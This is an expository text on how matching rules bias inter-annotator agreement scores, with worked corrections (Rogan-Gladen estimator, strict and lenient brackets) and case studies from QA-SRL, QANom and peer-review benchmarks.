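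The level of detail at which labels are compared can change measured agreement as much as differences in wording can. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared the criticisms that different reviewers made of the same scientific papers. Between two human reviewers, 43.8% of one's criticisms concerned a part of the paper that the other had also criticised, but only 25.8% matched a criticism the other had made. If one reviewer says that a chart lacks error bars and another objects to its colours, they agree only by the first measure.

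### A matching rule as a test with errors

Once researchers have decided what counts as equivalent, they can treat the matching rule like a medical test that sometimes gives the wrong result. Let $A$ be the share of compared pairs that are truly equivalent. The rule accepts equivalent pairs at rate $s$ and non-equivalent pairs at rate $f$, so its false rejection rate is $1-s$ and its false acceptance rate is $f$. The observed agreement is

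$$M = sA + f(1-A)$$

Suppose 950 of 1,000 label pairs are equivalent, and a strict rule accepts 80% of equivalent pairs ($s = 0.80$) and 2% of the others ($f = 0.02$). It accepts 760 of the equivalent pairs and one of the other 50, so observed agreement is 0.761 although true agreement is 0.95. Of the 239 mismatches, 190 (about four-fifths) are false rejections rather than real disagreements between workers.

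The formula can also be written as the true value with the two kinds of error taken out and put in:

$$M = A - (1-s)A + f(1-A)$$

When $f$ is small, the error is roughly $(1-s)A$, which grows with true agreement. The strict rule above understates agreement by 9 points if half the pairs are equivalent, and by 19 points if 95% are. Similarly, in simulations by Wullschleger and colleagues, exact matching was least accurate when annotators truly agreed. The effect was stronger when each annotator gave a set of labels instead of one. If a rule accepts 80% of equivalent pairs and an item has three, the rule will accept all three only about 51% of the time.

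Strict matching also understates improvements. Raising true agreement by 10 points raises observed agreement by only $10(s-f)$ points, or 7.8 here, so researchers who rewrite their instructions may underestimate how much the new version helped.

A lenient rule can have the opposite fault of accepting labels that really disagree. With $s = 0.98$ and $f = 0.40$, the same 1,000 pairs give an observed agreement of 0.951, close to the true 0.95, because the 19 false rejections and 20 false acceptances nearly cancel. The lenient rule makes 39 errors, compared with 191 for the strict rule, but it detects only 30 of the 50 real disagreements.

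The cancellation also depends on the dataset. If only 60% of pairs were equivalent, the lenient rule would report 74.8%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the point at which the two kinds of error balance:

$$A^* = \frac{f}{f + (1-s)}$$

Observed agreement is too high on average when true agreement is below the balance point, and too low when it is above. The balance point is 0.952 for the lenient rule and 0.09 for the strict one, so the strict rule understates agreement on almost any dataset researchers would consider publishing.

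### Measuring the two error rates

The direct way to estimate $s$ and $f$ is to have people judge a sample of pairs and compare their decisions with the rule's. Another way is to construct pairs whose relation we already know. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote mathematical answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, and tested whether four common answer checkers still accepted them. Acceptance ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. For one checker with its default settings, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the false rejections, and most of those rejections would be easy to fix.

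Some differences in Xin's study, such as extra text around an answer, had no fixed right result. Xin recorded which differences each checker claimed to handle, and counted a rejection as an error only when it involved one of those. This is the same principle as defining acceptable variation by the needs of the task.

Xin also tested answers that were wrong by one. Three checkers rejected them all. The fourth allowed a relative difference of one part in ten thousand, so it accepted all of those with a correct answer of 10,000 or more and rejected the rest. Its overall false acceptance rate of 16.0% therefore only reflects how many large answers were in the test.

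The false rejection rate also depends on the material. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic checking, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that rule-based checkers accepted on average 86% to 93% of correct answers to mathematics questions, but only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions. Rates from constructed pairs have a further weakness, because real workers do not add full stops, change units and reorder lists in the proportions a researcher chose. Before using such rates to correct an agreement figure, the researcher should weight them by how often each kind of difference occurs in the real labels.

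### Recovering the true agreement

Solving the formula for $A$ gives

$$\hat{A} = \frac{M-f}{s-f}$$

For the strict rule, this is (0.761 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 0.95. Epidemiologists call it the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on correcting disease rates for imperfect screening tests. The result depends on the assumed error rates, though not equally on both:

| Assumed $s$ | Assumed $f$ | Recovered $A$ |
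|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| 0.75 | 0.02 | 1.02 |

Changing $f$ hardly affects the estimate because few pairs are non-equivalent, but changing $s$ by five points moves it by about six points. The estimate in the last row is impossible because agreement cannot exceed 1. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that such a result means the assumed rates are incompatible with the observed one. This can happen when the assumed rates come from a sample that does not resemble the main data. The estimator fails if $s = f$, because the rule then accepts equivalent and non-equivalent pairs equally often, so its results contain no information about $A$.

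Researchers usually estimate $s$ and $f$ from a limited number of checked pairs, and the confidence interval should include that uncertainty. If $n$ pairs give the observed agreement, and people check $m_1$ equivalent and $m_0$ non-equivalent pairs, the variance is approximately

$$\text{Var}(\hat{A}) = \frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{M(1-M)}{n} + \frac{\hat{A}^2 s(1-s)}{m_1} + \frac{(1-\hat{A})^2 f(1-f)}{m_0}\right]$$

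With 1,000 pairs and exactly known error rates, the 95% interval for the strict rule would be about 0.92 to 0.98. If the rates are estimated from 100 equivalent and 100 non-equivalent pairs, the interval runs from 0.85 to the maximum of 1. Uncertainty about $s$ accounts for 89% of the variance. Checking 400 equivalent pairs instead of 100 would reduce the margin from 10 points to 6, while checking more non-equivalent pairs would barely change it. Lee and colleagues propose checking a small pilot sample first, then choosing the remaining pairs to reduce the larger source of uncertainty.

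Dividing by $s-f$ magnifies errors in $M$. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when this difference is small. When $s-f$ is 0.78, a one-point error in $M$ becomes a 1.3-point error in $\hat{A}$, but when it is 0.10, the same error becomes ten points.

Kim and colleagues applied the correction to 65,704 pairs of criticisms from their reviewers, using a language model to classify each pair as equivalent or not. On 164 pairs that people had already classified, the model classified as equivalent 61 of the 70 equivalent pairs and 3 of the 94 others, so $s$ was 0.87 and $f$ was 0.03.

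| Reviewers compared | Observed share | Corrected share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 6.0% | 3.4% | 0.0% to 7.7% |
| A human and an AI model | 7.5% | 5.1% | 0.3% to 9.0% |
| Two AI models | 20.7% | 20.9% | 16.2% to 25.4% |

Equivalent pairs are rare here, so false acceptances matter more than false rejections. By these estimates, about half of the apparent matches between two human reviewers were false. The figure for two AI models barely changed because it happened to be near 20%, where the two kinds of error cancel out at these error rates.

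The correction for human reviewers is fragile because the estimate of $f$ is based on only three errors. The 164 checked pairs also included no pairs of criticisms from two humans, so Kim and colleagues had to assume that the model's error rates would be the same for such pairs. They describe this assumption as plausible but untested.

### Why dataset builders still use strict rules

A strict matching rule takes little compute and always gives the same result on the same labels. Its matches are nearly always right. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested three rule-based checkers on mathematics answers and found that more than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. On one difficult dataset, however, the checkers accepted only 78% of the correct answers.

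High precision like this does not prove that a rule is good at catching real differences. If 95% of pairs are equivalent and a rule accepts 80% of those, it could also accept 15% of the non-equivalent pairs, and 99% of its matches would still be correct. To measure $f$, a researcher has to test the rule on pairs known to differ.

Researchers also use exact matching for spans because it is the usual practice. A researcher who adopts a looser rule can no longer compare scores with earlier datasets and may appear to have chosen the rule because it gives a higher score.

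Strict agreement is also the right figure when the benchmark scores systems by the same strict rule. If a second group of workers would match the reference answers 76% of the time under that rule, a system that does the task as well as they do should score about 76%. The figure is misleading when readers take it to mean that 24% of the labels are in dispute.

### Using a strict and a lenient score as a bracket

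Researchers who cannot estimate $s$ and $f$ may still be able to give a range for true agreement. A strict score is a lower bound if the rule wrongly accepts no more pairs than it wrongly rejects. A lenient score is an upper bound if the rule wrongly accepts at least as many pairs as it wrongly rejects. Both conditions hold if the strict rule never accepts a non-equivalent pair and the lenient rule never rejects an equivalent one.

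The two invented rules give a range of 0.761 to 0.951, which just includes the true value of 0.95. If true agreement were 0.97, the lenient rule would give 0.963, and the true value would fall above the range. A lenient rule that accepts everything the strict rule accepts will always score at least as high, but true agreement can still fall outside the two scores. For example, if both rules reject the same synonyms, both scores could be too low.

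A lenient score is easier to defend as an upper bound when researchers can check the lenient rule against a better one. *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (2026) studies AI agents that answer questions from databases. The researchers' own scorer passed 19 answers that the official scorer failed, and it made no errors in the other direction. On the hard questions, this raised accuracy by 5.7 points for one version of the agent and 3.0 for another. Because the errors all went one way, the score is a usable upper bound, but they can still distort a comparison if they favour one version over the other.

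All 19 answers failed exact matching and passed only because of the scorer's tolerance. This suggests that people can narrow a range efficiently by reading only the pairs that the two rules treat differently. In the invented example, 190 of the 1,000 pairs would match only under the lenient rule. If people read a random 100 of these and found 80 equivalent, and if the strict rule's acceptances and the lenient rule's rejections were all correct, the estimate would be 0.761 + 0.19 × 0.80 = 0.913. Reading a sample instead of all 190 would add only about 1.5 points of uncertainty.

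The bracket applies to the share of matching pairs. It also applies to F1 with one-to-one matching, because allowing more pairs to match never reduces the largest possible number of matches. It does not apply to kappa, because kappa can fall even when a looser rule raises raw agreement, just as it can when researchers merge categories.

The gap between a strict and a relaxed score reflects only the differences between the two matching rules. In *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026), a study of how the choice of reference labels affects a benchmark score, the relaxed rule ignores a span's type but still requires identical edges. The gap therefore measures disagreement about type among spans whose edges match. In *Chinese-SkillSpan* (2026), a dataset of skills in job advertisements, "relaxed" means that the spans overlap. Two expert coders had an F1 of 0.532 when the edges had to match exactly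 and 0.624 when the spans only had to overlap.

The researchers' figures suggest that differences in the number of spans marked reduce agreement more than differences in span edges, which they conclude remain a major source of difficulty. Precision of 0.707 and recall of 0.426 imply that one coder marked about 1.7 times as many spans as the other. That alone would limit F1 to about 0.75, however loose the rule for edges. Allowing overlaps recovers about a fifth of the total shortfall from perfect agreement, while the difference in the number of spans accounts for more than half.

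### What a one-step tolerance hides

For labels on an ordered scale, researchers often count labels one step apart as a match. *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) did this for a benchmark of claims that peer reviewers made about scientific papers. Each label records whether the paper supports the claim. Two people labelled 300 of the claims independently and settled their differences by discussion. Automated labels matched this consensus exactly on 90.3% of these claims and within one step on 97.0%.

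| Human consensus | Automated: supported | Automated: partially supported | Automated: not supported | Automated: not determined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 65 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Partially supported | 2 | 102 | 3 | 0 |
| Not supported | 1 | 7 | 69 | 1 |
| Not determined | 1 | 0 | 2 | 35 |

Of the 29 disagreements, 20 are one step apart, three are direct contradictions between "supported" and "not supported", and six involve "not determined", which has no place on the scale. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement comes from slightly different boundaries for partial support in the automated and human labels. The small number of direct contradictions supports this view.

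But the one-step differences are differences in meaning. Under the benchmark's definitions, the claim that a method "outperforms all baselines" is only partially supported if the method beats most of them. Changing that label to "supported" would mark a false claim as true. If the four labels differ in meaning, exact matching makes no errors on them, and the tolerant rule has a false acceptance rate of 20 out of 29, or 69%. True agreement would then be 90.3%, and the tolerant rule would overstate it.

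The tolerance, which counts one-step differences as matches, especially favors the middle label because it is one step from both ends. A labeller who marked every claim "partially supported" without reading it would match the humans on 36% of claims under exact matching and on 87% with the tolerance. The tolerance raises chance agreement from 0.28 to 0.65, so kappa improves only from 0.87 to 0.91, even though more than two-thirds of the disagreements disappear.

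It also hides a pattern in the errors. In 15 of the 20 one-step differences, the automated label was "partially supported" and the humans had chosen one end of the scale. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026), a study of predicted ratings on a scale from 0 to 10, recommends reporting the average size and direction of errors alongside exact and near matches. Here the average direction would reveal little, because eight of these labels were too low and seven too high. Readers need the full table to see that the automated labels favour the middle.

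It is also unclear which automated labels the humans were checking. The published table attributes them to language models that read the papers, but their totals look much more like those of a second set, which models derived from discussions between authors and reviewers. The two sets agree on only 21.9% of the benchmark's 800 claims, so close human agreement with one is weak evidence of agreement with the other. The second set was also not fully automated, because a person chose the final label for the 40% of claims on which the two models disagreed.

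The tolerant figure may be good enough for an editor who wants a rough list of doubtful claims to check. But the benchmark scores systems on exact labels, so a system that reproduced the human consensus perfectly on these 300 claims would score 90.3% against the automated labels.

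## Both effects in the QA-SRL dataset

The invented council example uses the QA-SRL format, and real QA-SRL data show both effects. Combining several workers' labels raised measured agreement, and a strict rule for comparing their questions lowered it. Researchers also checked some of the rule's decisions by hand, which allows an estimate of how much of the lost agreement was real disagreement.

### Describing an event with questions

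Semantic role labelling records who did what to whom, when and where. For each verb, an annotator marks the arguments, which are the phrases that name the event's participants and circumstances, and labels the role of each. Traditional schemes such as PropBank define a list of roles for every verb. Annotators need training to apply these lists, and PropBank's guide is 89 pages long.

*Question-Answer Driven Semantic Role Labeling* (He, Lewis and Zettlemoyer, 2015) replaced the lists with plain questions. Someone who has never heard of an "agent" can write "Who approved something?" and mark "the council". The question expresses the role, and the marked words are the argument.

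Annotators also find arguments this way that have no direct grammatical link to the verb. In one sentence, a politician called for an official's resignation and, when she did not resign, cut funding to her program. An annotator asked "Why was something cut by someone?" and marked "she did not resign" as the answer. PropBank would leave this argument out because it covers only those with a direct link.

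Every question has to fit a template with seven slots, some of which can stay empty:

| Question word | Auxiliary | Subject | Verb | Object | Preposition | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | was | something | cut | | by | someone |
| What | was | | approved | | | |
| What | did | someone | approve | | | |

The template limits the ways to ask about a role but still allows more than one. For example, the questions in the last two rows are both about the thing approved.

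### The 2018 corpus and its Dense set

The annotators in the study by He and colleagues were trained and paid by the hour, and they labelled only about 3,000 sentences. *Large-Scale QA-SRL Parsing* (FitzGerald, Michael and colleagues, 2018) moved the task to Amazon Mechanical Turk, where 1,165 workers covered 133,479 verbs in nine days. One worker wrote the questions for a verb and marked the answers. Two others then answered each question themselves or rejected it as invalid. For 5,205 sentences, three more workers repeated this check. Researchers call this part the Dense set and use it for testing.

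The instructions for the second check encouraged workers to be more critical. Agreement on whether a question was valid fell from 90.9% to 83.7%, but Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.51 to 0.55. Workers accepted 89.5% of the questions in the first round and 76.5% in the second, which lowered the agreement expected by chance from about 81% to about 64%.

Agreement on the answers also appeared to improve. A marked answer had a 74.8% chance of exactly matching another worker's in the original data and an 83.1% chance in the Dense set. Some increase was inevitable, because a match with any one other worker counted, and there were up to two others in the original data and up to five in the Dense set.

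The additional checks could not fix the corpus's main weakness, which was missing questions. A checker can reject a question but cannot add one, so coverage depends on the one person who wrote the questions. On a sample of 100 verbs, FitzGerald and colleagues measured a recall of 72.4%, compared with 86.6% for the annotators of He and colleagues. This was partly due to their consolidation rule, which removed a question after a single rejection. Keeping the rejected questions would have raised recall to 85.4% and lowered precision only from 95.7% to 94.9%.

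### Two writers and a reviewer

Roit and colleagues designed their protocol to find more of the missing roles. They began with an open round on Mechanical Turk and invited workers who had done reasonably well to train. The trainees read a short guide and labelled two practice rounds of 15 verbs each. After each round, they received detailed feedback by email on their errors and omissions. Training each worker took about two hours of the worker's time, which was paid, and about half an hour of the trainer's. The researchers kept 11 of the 30 trainees.

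Two of these workers then annotated each verb independently, and a third reviewed and combined their work. In one case, both annotators asked "Who identified something?", but one marked "The U.S. Geological Survey (USGS)" as the answer and the other left out the abbreviation. The reviewer recorded the full name and the abbreviation as two separate answers. In another case, one annotator asked "What might contain something?" and the other asked "What contains something?" about the same basin, and the reviewer kept the version with "might".

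The new annotations cover 2,000 sentences from the Dense set, half from Wikipedia and half from the news site Wikinews. They cost 54.2 cents per verb and contain 2.9 roles per verb on average. The Dense protocol cost about 51 cents per verb and produced 2.3 valid roles.

### The unlabelled and labelled scores

Roit and colleagues measure agreement with two F1 scores, both given here out of 100. The unlabelled score compares only the marked answers. Two answers match if their IoU is at least 0.5, and each answer can be matched only once. The labelled score counts a matched pair only if the two questions also pass a test called STRICT-MATCH.

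STRICT-MATCH requires the question word, the subject slot and the object slot to be the same. The questions must also agree in three other respects:

- negation, such as "did" against "didn't";
- voice, meaning active or passive;
- modality, meaning the presence of a word such as "might", "can" or "should" that changes whether the event is presented as fact.

The rule ignores tense, prepositions and the last slot of the template. Each pair of questions below asks about a single role:

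| Questions | Difference | STRICT-MATCH |
|---|---|---|
| "Why was something cut by someone?" and "Why did someone cut something?" | Voice, subject and object | Rejects |
| "Where was someone carried?" and "What was someone carried to?" | Question word | Rejects |
| "Who approved?" and "Who approved something?" | Object | Rejects |
| "What was given to someone?" and "What has been given by someone?" | Tense and preposition | Accepts |

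The third pair is invented, and the others come from Roit and colleagues, who use the last pair to show that one role can have several correct questions. That pair passes the rule as they describe it, because both questions have "someone" in the last slot.

In the council example, STRICT-MATCH would not match "What was approved?" with "What did someone approve?" because they differ in voice and in the subject slot. F1 then falls from 80 to 40, as it did when the questions had to be identical.

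Modality is a harder case. "What might contain something?" and "What contains something?" ask about the same role, so rejecting the match is an error if the benchmark is only meant to compare roles, but correct if it should also record whether the sentence states a fact or a possibility. *Asking It All* (2021), a study of generating questions for semantic roles, converts QA-SRL questions into a simpler standard form by removing tense, modality and negation and replacing "who" with "what". It keeps the difference between active and passive because a question's grammatical structure helps show which role it asks about.

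STRICT-MATCH can also treat questions about different roles as matching. "Who was something bought by?" asks for the buyer and "Who was something bought for?" asks for the recipient, but the questions differ only in the preposition. If one worker misread the sentence and both marked "his sister" as the answer, the rule would count this as full agreement. Such cases are probably rare, since two people who mark the same words for the same verb usually have the same role in mind.

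### Agreement before and after consolidation

Roit and colleagues found an average unlabelled F1 of 79.8 between individual workers, over ten comparisons covering 150 verbs. The average was 84.1 between consolidated annotations from separate groups of two writers and a reviewer, over four comparisons of 35 verbs each. Consolidation therefore removed about a fifth of the shortfall from perfect agreement.

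The paper gives no confidence interval for either figure, but a rough one is possible. *QASem Parsing* (Klein, Hirsch and colleagues, 2022) reports 7,095 answers for the dataset's 1,999 verbs, or about 3.5 per verb. At that rate, the comparisons cover around 500 answers on each side. If every answer were an independent match or mismatch, the gain of 4.3 points would have a margin of error of nearly five points, so the data are just compatible with no gain. Answers for the same verb are not independent, which probably widens the margin. Using the same verbs in both comparisons would narrow it, but the paper does not say whether the researchers did.

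A gain is still likely, because pooling recovers some of the answers each writer missed. But the gain is far below the 16 points that pooling would add if each writer independently found 80% of the answers and added no false ones. Probably the writers tended to miss the same answers, or the reviewers left in some wrong ones or judged cases differently.

### Which comparison the 67.8 belongs to

Right after the consolidated figure, Roit and colleagues report that labelled agreement averaged 67.8. They do not say whether this is agreement between individual workers or between consolidated annotations. Its position suggests the latter, but the wording fits either and is the same in the preprint. Klein, Mamou and colleagues (2020), in *QANom*, a follow-up that shares several authors, cite only the unlabelled scores and give the first as 79.9.

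The number is also easy to misquote because 67.8 appears twice more in the paper, as the recall of the Dense annotations in a manual check and as the precision of an automatic system on the test set.

It is unclear whether the labelled F1 of 67.8 is for individual workers or consolidated annotations, and this affects how much agreement is lost when questions must also match. If it is for individual workers, the requirement lowers F1 by 12.0 points, and 85% of matched answers also have matching questions. For consolidated annotations, the figures are 16.3 points and 81%. The percentages are labelled F1 divided by unlabelled F1, which gives the share of matched answers because both scores divide by the same total number of answers.

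Because only one figure is labelled, readers also cannot tell whether consolidation improved agreement on the questions. The rise from 79.8 to 84.1 applies only to the marked answers.

### The manual check against experts

Roit and colleagues think the drop occurs mainly because STRICT-MATCH rejects equivalent questions. Their evidence is a separate test on 100 verbs. To create an expert reference, they merged the Dense annotations with those of their own workers, and three of the authors then selected, corrected and added question-answer pairs without knowing which dataset each pair came from. They scored both datasets against this reference automatically, then checked the matching decisions by hand and corrected mistakes.

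| Annotations scored against the experts | Unlabelled F1 | Labelled F1 | Matched answers whose questions also match |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, automatic | 84.4 | 75.0 | 89% |
| New, corrected by hand | 91.6 | 91.6 | 100% |
| Dense, automatic | 68.3 | 50.4 | 74% |
| Dense, corrected by hand | 77.6 | 74.7 | 96% |

For the new annotations, labelled F1 rose by 16.6 points to equal the unlabelled score, which means that every correct answer also had a correct question. STRICT-MATCH accounts for only part of this rise, because the researchers also corrected decisions about answer spans, and these corrections alone raised unlabelled F1 by 7.2 points. The other 9.4 points, which were the original gap between the two scores, came from the questions.

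This result measures accuracy against a reference, whereas the 67.8 measures agreement between annotations. But if two groups both describe an argument's role correctly, their questions should be equivalent, so a perfect score against the experts suggests that two consolidated annotations rarely disagree about the role of an answer they both marked.

The inference is weaker for individual workers, whose questions no reviewer had corrected, because the researchers checked consolidated annotations. If the 67.8 is for individual workers, some of the drop could come from mistakes that reviewers later fixed.

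Two correct questions can also differ in meaning. Davidov and colleagues examined 50 automatically generated Hebrew questions that had failed an automatic test of equivalence even though their answers matched the reference answers. Fifteen meant the same as the reference question. Another ten were valid questions about a different argument, usually because the marked answers differed slightly. A judge checking only for correctness would accept all 25, but the test was wrong to reject only the first 15.

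The expert reference also came partly from the workers' questions, so any question that kept a worker's wording automatically matched that worker's annotation. STRICT-MATCH therefore probably rejected fewer equivalent questions in this test than it would between two groups who had written their questions separately.

The test still allows a rough estimate of how much of the drop comes from false rejections. Against the experts, STRICT-MATCH accepted 89% of the new annotations' correct questions. If it accepted equivalent questions at the same rate between workers and never accepted different ones, true labelled agreement would be 67.8 / 0.889 = 76.3. False rejections would then account for 8.5 points, which is about 70% of the drop if 67.8 is the agreement between individual workers and just over half if it is the agreement between consolidated annotations.

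The acceptance rate comes from only 100 verbs, and its sampling error alone gives a range of about 5 to 12 points for the false rejections. The shared wording probably made the acceptance rate too high, so the true figure for false rejections is more likely to be in the upper part of that range. The explanation is therefore plausible under both readings, though the evidence for "mainly" is stronger if the drop was 12.0 points.

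A more direct test would have been for people who did not know the hypothesis to read the rejected pairs and decide which were equivalent. At about 3.5 answers per verb, the agreement comparisons probably contained only 60 to 80 pairs in which the answers matched but the questions were rejected, so people could have read them all.

The manual check also gives a way to test whether the unlabelled agreement of 84.1 is reasonable. Suppose two consolidated annotations each have precision $p$ and recall $r$, make independent errors and never add the same false answer. If there are $T$ true answers, they share $r^2T$ of them, and each annotation contains $rT/p$ answers in total. Their F1 is then

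$$F_1 = \frac{2r^2T}{2rT/p} = pr$$

After correction by hand, the new annotations had a precision of 88.0% and a recall of 95.5%, so the formula gives an agreement of 0.84, the same as the measured figure. But the measured figure comes from automatic span matching, which misses some equivalent answers, so true agreement was probably higher. That would mean separate groups made some of the same errors.

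### How strict matching distorts comparisons

STRICT-MATCH lowered the score of the Dense annotations much more than that of the new annotations, which made the comparison between them unfair. With automatic matching, the new annotations led by 24.6 points of labelled F1 (75.0 against 50.4). After correction by hand, the lead was 16.9 points (91.6 against 74.7), nearly a third smaller. Correcting the span matching accounts for 2.1 points of this 7.7-point change, and correcting the question matching accounts for the other 5.6.

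From the table, STRICT-MATCH rejected about 11% of the correct questions in the new annotations and 23% of those in the Dense set. Roit and colleagues do not explain the difference. One likely reason is that their workers learned from a guide by the team that built the expert reference, so they tended to phrase questions as the experts did. A false rejection rate from one dataset can therefore be badly wrong for another. Applying the Dense rate to the agreement comparisons would imply that more than 100% of the matched answers had equivalent questions.

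Precision and recall reveal a larger distortion:

| Labelled score | New: precision | Dense: precision | New: recall | Dense: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 71.0 | 49.5 | 79.5 | 51.3 |
| Corrected by hand | 88.0 | 83.1 | 95.5 | 67.8 |

The manual scores show that the Dense annotations are incomplete but that most of their labels are right. The automatic scores make them look inaccurate as well, with half of their labels wrong. Under manual scoring, the difference in precision shrinks from 21.5 points to 4.9, while the difference in recall hardly changes, from 28.2 to 27.7. Someone relying on the automatic scores might have spent money checking the old questions when the dataset needed new ones.

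The Dense set's automatic precision may also be low because the set keeps every worker's version of an answer. When the researchers scored such data automatically, they ignored extra answers that matched the reference and counted each cluster of overlapping unmatched answers as one error. This avoids most, but not all, double penalties. For example, "Reports" and "Reports from Minnesota" have an IoU of only 0.33, so if the reference contains one, the other does not match it.

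A comparison with PropBank gives separate evidence that the new labels are mostly right. On 200 newspaper sentences, the new annotations contained 93.0% of PropBank's arguments, but only 73.3% of the new answers matched a PropBank argument. Roit and colleagues examined 100 of the unmatched answers and found only 32 to be wrong or incomplete. Most of the others were implicit arguments that PropBank does not cover. Adjusting for this raises estimated precision to about 91%, close to the 88.0% from the expert check, although the same team made both judgements.

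Automatic systems lose points for the same reasons. Roit and colleagues tested the system that FitzGerald and colleagues had trained to write QA-SRL annotations. On the Wikinews development data, its labelled F1 was 52.6 by automatic scoring and 72.8 in a manual check of 50 verbs. Unlabelled F1 rose much less, from 70.1 to 75.5. The manual figures cover a smaller sample, but a 20-point difference in labelled F1 matters when judging whether the system is good enough to use.

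Matching the answer spans alone can also reject acceptable answers. Klein and colleagues examined 50 answers by a newer system that the automatic comparison had counted as wrong, and judged 42% of them acceptable. They also examined 50 reference answers that the system had apparently missed, and found that it had given a correct counterpart for 40%. From these samples they estimated that its true precision was 87.0% instead of 76.2%, and its true recall 78.6% instead of 62.4%. Some of the acceptable answers had different span boundaries from the reference answers, while others came from a different but reasonable reading of the sentence.

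A strict rule can also favour systems that have learned the reference's wording. Davidov and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-4o, which saw two examples of the task, with a much smaller model that they had trained on thousands of automatically translated QA-SRL questions. The reference questions were hand-corrected versions of such translations. The researchers scored both systems once by requiring identical questions and once by accepting questions that a language model rated as sufficiently similar in meaning:

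| Language | Trained model's lead, identical questions | Trained model's lead, similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| French | 8.9 | 0.8 |
| Hebrew | 10.7 | 4.4 |
| Russian | 5.1 | 6.1 |

In French, nearly the whole lead disappeared, which suggests that the trained model had mostly learned how to phrase the questions. In Russian the lead grew slightly, so strict matching does not always favour the trained model. The similarity test was cautious. On a sample of Hebrew questions that people had judged, 96% of the pairs it accepted were equivalent, but it missed 30% of the equivalent pairs. Davidov and colleagues also trained a separate model for each language, and its lead over GPT-4o stayed almost the same when they varied the similarity threshold from 0.70 to 0.90.

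Loosening the rule can also hide a real difference. FitzGerald and colleagues compared two ways of generating questions. The first chose the word for each slot separately, while the second took the earlier slots into account. The second matched the reference question exactly 47.2% of the time, against 44.2% for the first. When only the question word, subject, object and last slot had to match, its lead shrank to 62.3% against 62.0%. But when crowd workers judged the output, the second method was much more accurate. Many of the first method's questions were ungrammatical, and the relaxed rule ignored the auxiliary, verb and preposition slots, where some of those faults would appear.

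## Other matching rules in QANom and QADiscourse

STRICT-MATCH compares questions slot by slot, so it rejects many pairs that ask for the same thing with different grammar. Two papers that reuse the QA-SRL protocol for other kinds of relation match questions differently. *QANom* (Klein and colleagues) compares the roles that questions ask about, and *QADiscourse* (Pyatkin, Klein and colleagues, 2020) compares only the questions' opening words.

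### From questions to roles

QANom covers nouns that name events, such as "proofs" in "Thomas has provided different proofs for the existence of God". A worker first decides whether the noun describes an event in its sentence, as "organization" does in "the organization of conferences" but not in "health care organization". If the noun describes an event, the worker writes QA-SRL questions with the related verb, such as "What has someone proved?"

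Klein and colleagues then map every question to a role, using rules that He and colleagues devised for verbs in 2015. The roles are the subject, the direct object, the indirect object, the object of a particular preposition, and circumstances such as where, when and why. Two questions are equivalent if they map to the same role.

"What has someone proven?" and "What has been proven by someone?" both map to the direct object. In the first question, "someone" fills the subject slot and the object slot is empty, so "what" stands for the direct object. In the second, "what" is the subject of a passive verb, which corresponds to the direct object of the active verb. STRICT-MATCH would reject the pair because the voice and the subject slot differ.

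The mapping looks at the question word, the subject and object slots and the preposition, but not at tense, modality or negation. The role list implies these results for some pairs from the QA-SRL data and the earlier examples:

| Questions | STRICT-MATCH | Role mapping |
|---|---|---|
| "What was approved?" and "What did someone approve?" | Rejects | Accepts |
| "What contains something?" and "What might contain something?" | Rejects | Accepts |
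| "Where was someone carried?" and "What was someone carried to?" | Rejects | Rejects |
| "Who was something bought by?" and "Who was something bought for?" | Accepts | Rejects |

The mapping is looser than STRICT-MATCH about voice and modality but stricter about prepositions. It can still reject equivalent questions because it relies on grammatical roles. For example, it maps "What increased?" to a subject and "What was increased?" to a direct object, though the answer to both may be "exports".

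It is unclear whether the mapping produces fewer false rejections overall. In *QASem Parsing*, Klein and colleagues applied it to verbs to score FitzGerald and colleagues' system. The system's unlabelled F1 was 68.3 and its labelled F1 was 46.4, so the questions matched for 68% of the matched answers. In Roit and colleagues' Wikinews test of the same system, STRICT-MATCH accepted the questions for 75%. The two tests used different sentences, and *QASem Parsing* required an IoU of 0.3 rather than 0.5, which lets in poorly matched answers whose questions are more likely to differ.

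### Why the role score exceeds the span score

Klein and colleagues measured agreement for QANom on 87 sentences containing 318 candidate nouns. They compared the annotations of individual workers, then compared the consolidated annotations of separate groups, each with two writers and a reviewer.

| | Individual workers | Consolidated |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the noun names an event (accuracy) | 81.8 | 85.6 |
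| Answer spans (F1) | 67.2 | 77.1 |
| Roles (F1) | 72.3 | 80.5 |

The role scores are higher than the span scores, so they cannot be labelled F1, which counts only questions whose answers also match. Klein and colleagues define labelled F1 elsewhere in the paper but do not explain how they counted the roles here. They most likely compared the roles each worker asked about, whether or not the marked answers matched.

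The paper's appendix shows how that could produce a higher score. Workers can ask about "the existence of God" with one question, or split it between "What did someone prove about someone?" and "Who did someone prove something about?" Suppose two workers label "proofs" in these two ways:

| Role | Worker 1 | Worker 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Thomas | Thomas |
| Direct object | the existence of God | existence |
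| Object of "about" | no question | God |

Worker 1 marked a four-word answer that includes "Existence" and "God", so each word has an IoU of 0.25 with that answer, below QANom's threshold of 0.3. Only "Thomas" matches, so the span F1 is 2 × 1 / (2 + 3) = 0.4. But both workers asked about a subject and a direct object, so the role F1 is 2 × 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.8.

The same happens when a question has several answers and one worker marks only some of them. Questions with several answers are fairly common, since the test set has 6,064 answers to 4,886 questions.

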